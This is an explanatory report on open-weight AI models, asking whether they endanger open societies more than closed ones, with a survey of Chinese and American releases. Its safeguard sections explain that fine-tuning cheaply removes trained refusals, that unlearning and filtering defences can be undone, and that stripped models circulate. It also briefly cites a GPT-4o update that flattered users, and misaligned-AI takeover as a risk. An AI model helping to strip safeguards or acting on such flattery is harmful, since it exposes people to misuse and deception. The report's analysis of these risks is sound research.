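# Open-weight AI models in open and closed political systems

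## What are open weights, and why might they endanger open societies most?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and other people can use the model only through a hosted service such as a chatbot. Anthropic's Claude is closed, while Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are open-weight.

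The difference became the subject of a political dispute in July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American models. Some US officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict the technology, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Most of the dispute concerned American business and security, but there is also a more general worry behind it. Open societies let companies publish such models and mostly don't regulate private computer use, so they may have the most to fear from what people do with the models. This report calls that worry the exposure argument, the claim that open-weight models endanger open societies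 more than closed societies.

### What a developer hands over with the weights

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them until the model predicts well, and a set of files then stores whatever the model has learned. Copying those files costs almost nothing, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research that more than 100 experts helped to shape, reports that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

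Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to a model, from least to most open. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, people can use it through an app, and at the third, through code. At the fourth, customers can adapt the model through a service, but the developer keeps the weights. At the fifth, the level that matters here, users can download the weights, as with Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. The last two levels add the training data and code, with restrictions on use at the sixth and none at the seventh.

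Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. In software, open source means that outsiders get the full materials and a licence to change and pass them on. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and training code, so nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts matter less for safety, because a person needs only the weights and the means to run them to use or alter the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the publication of weights alone as an open release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, produced the framework jointly. Licences also make little difference to safety. Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military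 use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used the models.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and those refusals are part of the weights, so they are included in the download. A closed developer also filters requests and answers, watches for patterns of abuse and shuts abusers' accounts. These protections run on the developer's servers and are not in the download, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer decides whether to install a filter.

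Anyone who has a model's weights can change the refusals trained into it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data and costs far less than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning is one of the main reasons people want open weights. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and speakers of a small language can teach it their language without waiting for a large company to do it. But fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo the refusals, and Bengio and colleagues judge safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident. Several developers are trying to increase tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes by someone who has the weights.

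### Why nobody can undo a release

When a company finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can correct or withdraw the model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users must choose to install it, and anyone exploiting the flaw has no reason to. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the files, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual malicious users because copies become harder to find. Deletion does not affect copies that people have already stored or uploaded elsewhere. Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward.

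Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), a letter from some of the strongest supporters of open weights, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, made the same point in a statement a few days later, but he and the signatories disagree about what follows. The signatories argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, that defenders need models of similar strength, and that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more than defenders. His example is biology, where an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a vaccine programme takes years. Both sides have a commercial interest in their position. Anthropic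 sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that use open ones.

Whoever is right about attack and defence, a measure must be taken before publication if it is to reach every copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore puts great weight on what developers do before release. Developers can, for example, give auditors full access first, or release the model to gradually larger groups and stop if something goes wrong.

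The harm of a release is usually judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. If a criminal can get the same help from a model that has been public for a year, a new model of equal ability adds little risk, even though its release is permanent. The weakness of this measure is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking reckless.

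### Open and closed political systems

The word "open" means something different when it describes a society. An open political system has contested elections, free media and courts that can bind the government. In a closed political system, the rulers face no real electoral contest and control the media, the courts and public association. Several organisations score countries on these observable traits. One is the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the institute's data to sort countries into four types.

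| Type | Observable traits | Number at end of 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; courts and legislature constrain the executive; the law protects civil liberties | 31 | Germany, Japan, Taiwan |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; satisfactory freedom of expression and association | 56 | United States, United Kingdom, Brazil |
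| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections take place, but they and the basic freedoms fall short | 57 | India, Russia, Singapore |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive; basic freedoms absent | 35 | China, Vietnam, United Arab Emirates |

Liberal democracies fit the definition of an open system, and closed autocracies that of a closed one. The countries in between are harder to place. Nord and colleagues put 21 of them so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could move them across it. V-Dem classifies India and Singapore as autocracies even though both hold multiparty elections.

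The United States is also hard to classify, and it matters because so much of the debate takes place there. In 2025 it dropped out of V-Dem's highest category for the first time in over fifty years, mainly because Congress and other checks constrained the president less, while its elections held up. V-Dem adds that it could still belong in the higher category. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which uses a different cut-off, also records a decline but still rates the United States Free. It scores countries out of 100, with up to 40 points for political rights and up to 60 for civil liberties. The United States scored 81, down three points over the year, a larger drop than in almost any other Free country, while China scored 9. On the definition above, the United States remains an open system, though a less secure one than it was.

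For the exposure argument, a regime's label matters less than its particular powers, such as whether the government can order a company to withdraw a model without a court stopping it, or watch what people do on their own computers. V-Dem's types are some guide to the legal limits on such powers, but very little guide to whether a state is competent to use them. V-Dem classes Haiti, Somalia and Yemen as closed autocracies, yet their governments do not control all of their own territory. People who think closed societies are safer from open-weight models usually have China in mind.

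### The exposure argument

Samuel Hammond came close to this argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He wrote that China's rulers studied the internet's role in the Arab Spring, put more money into surveillance and other controls, and then treated widely available AI as a greater threat of the same kind. Draft Chinese rules from 2023 would have required user verification and security reviews for models like ChatGPT, and would have banned content that subverts state power. Hammond thought liberal democracies were "unlikely to ever adopt such strict controls over AI", even if they could enforce them.

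Hammond was concerned less about any single attack than about governments slowly losing authority as private actors adopt AI faster than they do. Bullock and Hammond (2025) later warned in *AGI, governments, and free societies* that artificial general intelligence could either give states unprecedented surveillance powers or spread so quickly to non-state actors that governments lose legitimacy and the ability to govern.

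Hammond's 2023 essay is about AI in general, but one of its observations applies to open weights. He noted that liberal states leave much of their surveillance and rule-making to private companies, which impose conditions that would seem draconian if a government imposed them. The provider of a closed model is one such gatekeeper, since it checks requests and bans customers without the need for legislation. A downloaded model has no such gatekeeper. A liberal state therefore loses private policing it relied on, while a state that polices its citizens directly may lose less, which is a good reason to suspect that the political system makes a difference.

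Written out in full, the exposure argument has five premises:

1. Open societies permit the release of open-weight models, and closed societies do not.
2. Once a developer has released the weights, anyone can obtain them.
3. Whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards.
4. The resulting model can do grave harm, either through misuse or because a misaligned AI escapes control.
5. Closed governments can shield their own territory from this harm, and open governments cannot.

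Only the first and last premises mention political systems. If anyone can obtain the weights and strip the safeguards, and the result is dangerous, then people in Boston and Beijing are both exposed. The three middle premises give no reason to think that open societies are *uniquely* exposed, facing a danger that others escape. The exposure argument as defined here needs only the weaker claim that everyone is exposed and open societies somewhat more so, though its supporters often write as if they had shown the stronger one.

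Premise 1, about where models come from, is hard to reconcile with the fact that China now produces the best open-weight models, as Scott Alexander remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). The argument could hold without this premise, because a model released by a closed society can still harm an open one. But if the dangerous models come from abroad, a democracy cannot remove the danger by forbidding its own companies to publish weights.

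Obtaining the weights, which is all premise 2 covers, is also different from running them. Tse and colleagues note that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so misuse of them is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. Premise 2 is in tension with premise 5. If anyone can obtain the weights, people inside closed states can too, so the shield must be something other than keeping the files out.

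Premise 4 combines two quite different harms, misuse and misaligned AI takeover. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so the police have a culprit to look for. In a misaligned AI takeover, an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend gains control that people cannot take back. Amodei lists both misuse and alignment problems among the risks of open weights. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind the framework, releases open-weight models itself. Alexander worries more about human misuse, since he expects closed models to stay some months ahead and to give warning.

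Developers can partly measure how capable models are at dangerous tasks. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about the practical know-how and troubleshooting behind biological threats. The top models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. How much the model would help an actual attacker is harder to know than how well it does on a test.

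Premise 5 covers at least three abilities: keeping the weights out of the country, catching people at home who misuse them, and withstanding attacks from abroad. A government might do one of these well and another badly. Censoring websites, for example, does not protect a country from an epidemic that began elsewhere. The premise also includes the claim that open governments will not or cannot protect themselves, which Alexander rejects. He expects the public to resist precautions until the first serious harm and then demand drastic ones, so that governments ban open-weight models long before the damage becomes catastrophic. If he is right, open societies will still act, but later than closed ones.

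The argument does not cover another danger that often comes up in the same discussions. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He writes that this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret.

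### One model, a user in Berlin and a user in Shanghai

A model released in one country can harm another. American officials once worried mainly about American releases. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, warned in *Geopolitical Considerations* that available weights could help "countries of concern" build stronger AI industries. Kimi K3, however, came from China and caused alarm in Washington. Following such a model from its developer to its users shows which government could intervene, and when.

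Moonshot AI first has to train the model, which takes advanced chips. The US government has some indirect influence over this step. Amodei wants it to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He also favors action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese government has more direct influence because the company is subject to its orders.

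Before a developer publishes a model, a government could require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks and forbid the release if the model fails. Only the Chinese government could impose this on Kimi K3's developer. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but admits that it would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is also in China's interest.

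The files are then uploaded to a hosting platform. The best known is Hugging Face, an American company, so a foreign model hosted there comes within reach of American law. The US government could try to have the files taken down, and the company could contest that in court, but anyone could download a copy in the meantime.

Suppose two people download the same files, one in Berlin and one in Shanghai. A model this capable needs more computing power than most people own, so the user in Berlin will probably rent servers. The rental company can ask who she is and what she is doing, and the law can require it to ask. If she has enough hardware of her own, she can run the model without going through a company, and the police need grounds for suspicion before they can search her home. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that misuse is difficult to monitor after release.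 As Özcan and colleagues explain, it encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning those who build on the model.

The user in Shanghai lives under a government with wider powers. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models and deal largely with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A company that offers the public a chatbot running on Kimi K3 in China has to comply. The authorities can also block foreign hosting sites, and no independent court will overrule them. But someone who already has the files and runs them on private hardware is not offering a service to anyone, and the model works without an internet connection. Whether the police in Shanghai would notice sooner than the police in Berlin depends on how closely they watch private machines,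 which cannot be determined from the text of the regulations.

Suppose, finally, that one of the two uses the model to break into the computers of a hospital in Brazil. The developer is in China, the hosting platform is American, the attacker is in Germany or China, and the patients are Brazilian. Brazil's government had no say in the earlier stages. It can help the hospital secure its systems and ask another country to make an arrest. A Brazilian ban on Kimi K3 would not have stopped the attack. Amodei makes a similar point about the proposed American ban, which he says would bind legitimate businesses, when the people to worry about are unlikely to be among them.

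## How well do safeguards survive once weights are public?

The users in Berlin and Shanghai both download Kimi K3 with its refusals in place. Premise 3 of the exposure argument is that either of them can then remove the safeguards. Some safeguards were never in the files, so there is nothing to remove. Anyone with modest technical skill can remove the refusals. Researchers still disagree about whether users can also add knowledge that a developer deliberately kept out of the model.

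### What the download leaves behind

A closed provider's filters, monitoring and account bans operate outside the model, so publishing the weights removes them immediately, even if nobody modifies the model. Publication also removes identity checks on customers and labels that mark the model's output as AI-generated. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released separate filtering models with their open weights, but anyone who runs the main model can switch such a filter off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Tse and colleagues think filters are still worth publishing, because they prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users.

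Developers also lose the power to withdraw a faulty model once its weights are public. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, one of its closed models, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It has no such option with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote.

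Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through their service, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override the model's refusals, as it can with open-weight models. But the provider still has its filters and can close the customer's account.

The only safeguards left in a downloaded model come from what training put into the weights or kept out of them. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a virus more infectious or lack the information to do so. These two safeguards present very different obstacles to an attacker.

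### Why trained refusals are shallow

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when the developer trains it to predict a huge collection of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A much shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, later teaches it to refuse certain requests. This changes the model's answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that calls the product of fine-tuning a "wrapper" on top of capabilities that are still there. More fine-tuning can remove the wrapper, and this needs little data because the model already knows the subject and only has to stop refusing to discuss it.

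OpenAI confirmed this on its own model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost none of their unsafe requests. Its scores on general benchmarks held up, so an attacker could remove the refusals and still have a capable model.

Refusals also matter more as models improve. Removing them from a weak model adds little danger, because the model has few dangerous capabilities for refusals to block. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between models with and without refusals widens as models get larger.

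### Attempts to make safeguards stick

Tamper-resistant training is meant to fix refusals more firmly in the weights. In a common version, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model until its refusals survive them. Unlearning is meant to erase a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject. A related technique, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing whenever the subject comes up.

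Designers of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or even tens of thousands of examples. Independent tests have found them weaker. Casper and colleagues report that the best defence lasted several hundred steps of fine-tuning under independent attack, and many fail within dozens. A step is one adjustment of the weights and usually covers several examples, so the two sets of figures are closer than they look, but neither is high. Casper and colleagues suggest that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives a developer a commercial reason not to use them.

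Unlearning has also tended to hide knowledge instead of deleting it, according to Tse and colleagues. In one line of research, fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject broke leading methods. Even complete deletion might not be enough, because a capable model can use information that the user puts into the prompt. A newer idea is to confine dangerous abilities to separate modules during pretraining and withhold them at release, but researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

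### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, since erasing it later is so hard. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of suspicious ones, such as "pathogen". This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

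O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. When the questions didn't list the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they showed no visible loss of general knowledge. The researchers next tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best rival defences.

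O'Brien and colleagues are frank about how far this goes. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and they admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more. They think the better obstacle may be the data. The WMDP questions and training texts cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of real weapons knowledge could be harder to put together. The filter also did nothing against a user who supplied the missing facts. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking blocked that approach, but no defence in the study survived fine-tuning and supplied text together. (O'Brien and colleagues add that an attacker who can already find the right papers may not gain much from a model that reads them.)

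*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), challenges the main result of *Deep Ignorance*. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same answers, and some of them learn faster than others. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* for only 293 steps on the WMDP biology material. Before some runs, they changed the weights in a way that took little compute and left the model's answers the same. The filtered model reached 69.3% accuracy on the training material with this change and 58.5% without it, while the ordinary unfiltered model reached 68.9%. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

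Rosati and colleagues also prove with a toy example that a model's lack of information about a harmful task doesn't guarantee it will be slow to learn that task. Their model contains no information about the task at release and masters it in a single step. A model that has read plenty of permitted biology may need to learn very little more to perform a harmful task.

Their experiment is weaker than their theory. The two models nearly tied in accuracy on the training material, where a model can do well by memorising. On questions it had not trained on, the prepared filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, with only three runs of each. Some of that accuracy may come from test technique, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of the benchmark. The headline comparison is also uneven, because the filtered model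 had been prepared for fast learning and the unfiltered one had not. An attacker can evidently catch up with few resources, but the filter may still have had some effect. The paper's introduction suggests that filtering may give "little to no" tamper resistance, while its discussion says only that missing information cannot by itself certify it. The narrower claim is more credible, and it is still a problem for a developer who wants to promise the public that a filtered model is safe to release.

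OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. This suggests that partial filtering achieves little. It does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the text on a subject is a much milder measure than removing it.

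Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an unsolved problem for filtering, and a developer who sells a model to programmers can hardly remove material about how software breaks from the training data.

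### What developers test before release

If attackers can alter a model, its behaviour as released is a poor guide to its risk. The developer has to attack the model before release and measure the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In that test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training systems, which are better than most real attackers could get.

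They trained one version for biology, using specialist datasets and teaching it to use a web browser more effectively, and another for hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions. They compared both with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, or bring a comparable increase in cyber risk. For biology, they also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

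The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how but lost to it on OpenAI's other tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The hacking version barely improved on the original. In simulated attacks on a computer network, every model scored zero without hints from the testers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

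This is the most thorough published test of its kind discussed here, but it has gaps. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. That error made gpt-oss look riskier than it was relative to its rivals, so it does not undermine the finding that the release added little risk. A more serious worry is that OpenAI judged its own product by its own standard. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the decision had no outside oversight and that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with whatever models already existed, a baseline that changes as new models appear. Wallace and colleagues concede part of this when they advise developers to weigh a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

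The hacking result is probably the most out of date. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general clumsiness, such as misusing tools, wasting time on slow commands and giving up on promising approaches. Newer open-weight models are much better at long tasks. When Amazon introduced its open-weight model Ergo in December 2026, it reported a score of 65.4% on Amazon's own software engineering tasks, against 55.3% for GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model of the previous generation (Amazon, 2026). A model like this may not fail the 2025 hacking tests for the same reasons.

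Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example, at least at first. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular model family from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations that released language models in 2025. Six organisations mentioned screening the training data for safety, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the others may have run tests without reporting them.

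That survey stops in October 2025, before the release of today's leading models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Ergo, so it cannot show whether OpenAI is still alone. There are signs that the norm is changing. Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026 with Z.ai's participation, call adversarial fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open release, though the example they cite is still OpenAI's. They also describe Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. Z.ai first had selected security partners evaluate the model, then offered wider access through a hosted service, and released the weights only after safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not say whether those evaluations included an attempt to retrain the model for harm.

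### Safeguards lost by accident, and altered models in circulation

Many people weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets eroded a model's refusals. A hospital that trains a model on its own notes could end up with one that refuses less, and might never find out, since few hospitals would test it with questions about nerve agents. In the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. This is a good argument for filtering even if Rosati and colleagues are right about determined attackers, because most people who fine-tune a model are not attacking it.

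People who want a model without refusals rarely have to make one, because a skilled team can remove the refusals once and upload the result for others to download. Premise 3 is therefore a little too strong as a claim about everyone who holds the weights, but this hardly matters, since one capable person can do the work for the rest.

Published figures on how many altered models exist are rough. Özcan and colleagues write that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues also refer to thousands of altered text models. Neither gives a method for the count, which could include many near-copies of the same model. A better count would be difficult, because Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing the ancestry of the models on Hugging Face with current methods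 would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive each day. Such a count would still miss copies on private machines, and it would not show how many people use the altered models or whether they use them for crime or for legitimate purposes such as writing fiction. Some of the harm is clear, however, as Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

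Fine-tuning can remove safeguards regardless of the political system of the developer or the user. It changes the numbers in a file, and it works the same way on an American model in Shanghai as on a Chinese one in Berlin, provided the user has the hardware. Developers' testing practices do not divide neatly along political lines either. In the 2025 survey, Google, Microsoft and IBM reported no more tampering tests than Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. A government can demand tests before a release or prosecute people who misuse an altered model, but it cannot make the refusals in a published file harder to remove. The same kind of retraining can also remove the political censorship that Beijing requires.

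## Which countries release the strongest open models, and why?

Politics could still matter earlier, when a company decides whether to publish a model at all. Premise 1 is that open societies permit such releases and closed societies do not. This has held for open societies so far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. But the premise has been wrong about closed societies since at least January 2025.

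### From Llama to Kimi

Open-weight language models were at first mostly a Western product. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of them and found that Mistral AI, a French start-up, dominated downloads after ChatGPT appeared. Meta's Llama 3 models took over in 2024.

In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) counted Chinese and American open models using data from the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese total rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, and the American total from 213 to 622. The Chinese government claimed a Chinese total of 1,509 in July 2025. Luong warns that some counts include every fine-tuned variant, which inflates the figure for a country whose developers fine-tune a lot.

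In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 changed its competitors' plans. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but one of its directors, Li Zixuan, later said that R1's success changed its leaders' minds. Baidu and Moonshot AI also moved from mostly closed development towards open release in 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*.

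By the summer of 2026, Chinese companies were publishing their best models within weeks of each other. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and uploaded the weights on July 27. On August 13, DeepSeek released the finished version of V4 Pro, which scored 62.7 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, up from 12.8 for the preview version. On the same day, Alibaba published a version of Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion weights. Lv (2026) reported in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that this was the first model Alibaba had released from its flagship Max tier. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on September 4, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro two months later.

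American companies kept publishing weights, but mostly for smaller models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives Hugging Face figures for the first seven months of 2026. Each month's largest Chinese open model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, while the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months. The exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Most American releases with more than 100 billion weights were Chinese models that an American company had fine-tuned, compressed or converted for its own chips.

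The American position improved later in the year. Meta had reportedly considered keeping its next flagship closed, but it released the open-weight Muse Glimmer in August and said it would publish the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Amazon published Ergo on December 1.

### Downloads and use abroad

By March 2026, Lambert and Brand had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese language models from Hugging Face, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. Chinese models had taken the lead only the previous summer. They also found that the share of new derivatives (models made by fine-tuning or adapting a published one) that came from Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model the user picks, the Chinese share of the text that open models handled rose from under 3% to over 70% in 14 months.

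Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most downloads of Chinese models. Alibaba told reporters in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months and had more than 300,000 derivatives, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Other sources give much lower numbers. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen had 154 million downloads in February 2026, a rate that would give less than a billion in six months, so Alibaba is probably counting many more files. Hugging Face counted just over 170,000 Qwen derivatives at the end of November, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the platform's autumn report.

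Download counts are a poor measure of a model's influence and an even poorer measure of its danger. Automated software tests download the same small models repeatedly, while a company that downloads a large model once may serve it to millions of people. 华尔街见闻 reports that, among models of known size, those with under a billion weights make up 83% of Hugging Face downloads and those with over 100 billion make up 1%. The exposure argument concerns models capable enough to do grave harm, and download totals provide almost no information about those. American models also do better among the large ones. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size, and found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target.

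There are many examples of foreign organisations using Chinese models, but few good measurements of how many do. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen, and Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. Luong repeats a venture capitalist's estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but calls it rough.

Scientists leave a better record, because they name the models they use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used, not just mentioned. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 22% used Qwen and 44% used OpenAI's GPT models. Much of Qwen's share came from China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those with a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with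 no visible link to China. Researchers without such a link chose other open-weight models, such as Llama, about twice as often as Chinese ones. So as of June 2026, Chinese models had a strong but not dominant position in science outside China. Dunivin's data end before the release of Kimi K3.

### How far behind the closed models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a capability index to when the open model's weights became public.

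| Model | Developer's country | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on this index. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models, about three months further behind than Kimi. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's lag rose from 64 to 93 days within a month of its release.

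Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Hugging Face gives a range of two to five months. All of these estimates compare publicly available models. As Raschka notes, closed developers may have stronger unreleased models, so the real lag could be longer.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model, on purpose or by accident, for questions they have seen. Open-weight models may therefore be less capable at unfamiliar work than the headline lag suggests. Even the longer gap would give governments only months to act on the early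 warning that Scott Alexander expects from closed models.

### Why Chinese companies give their weights away

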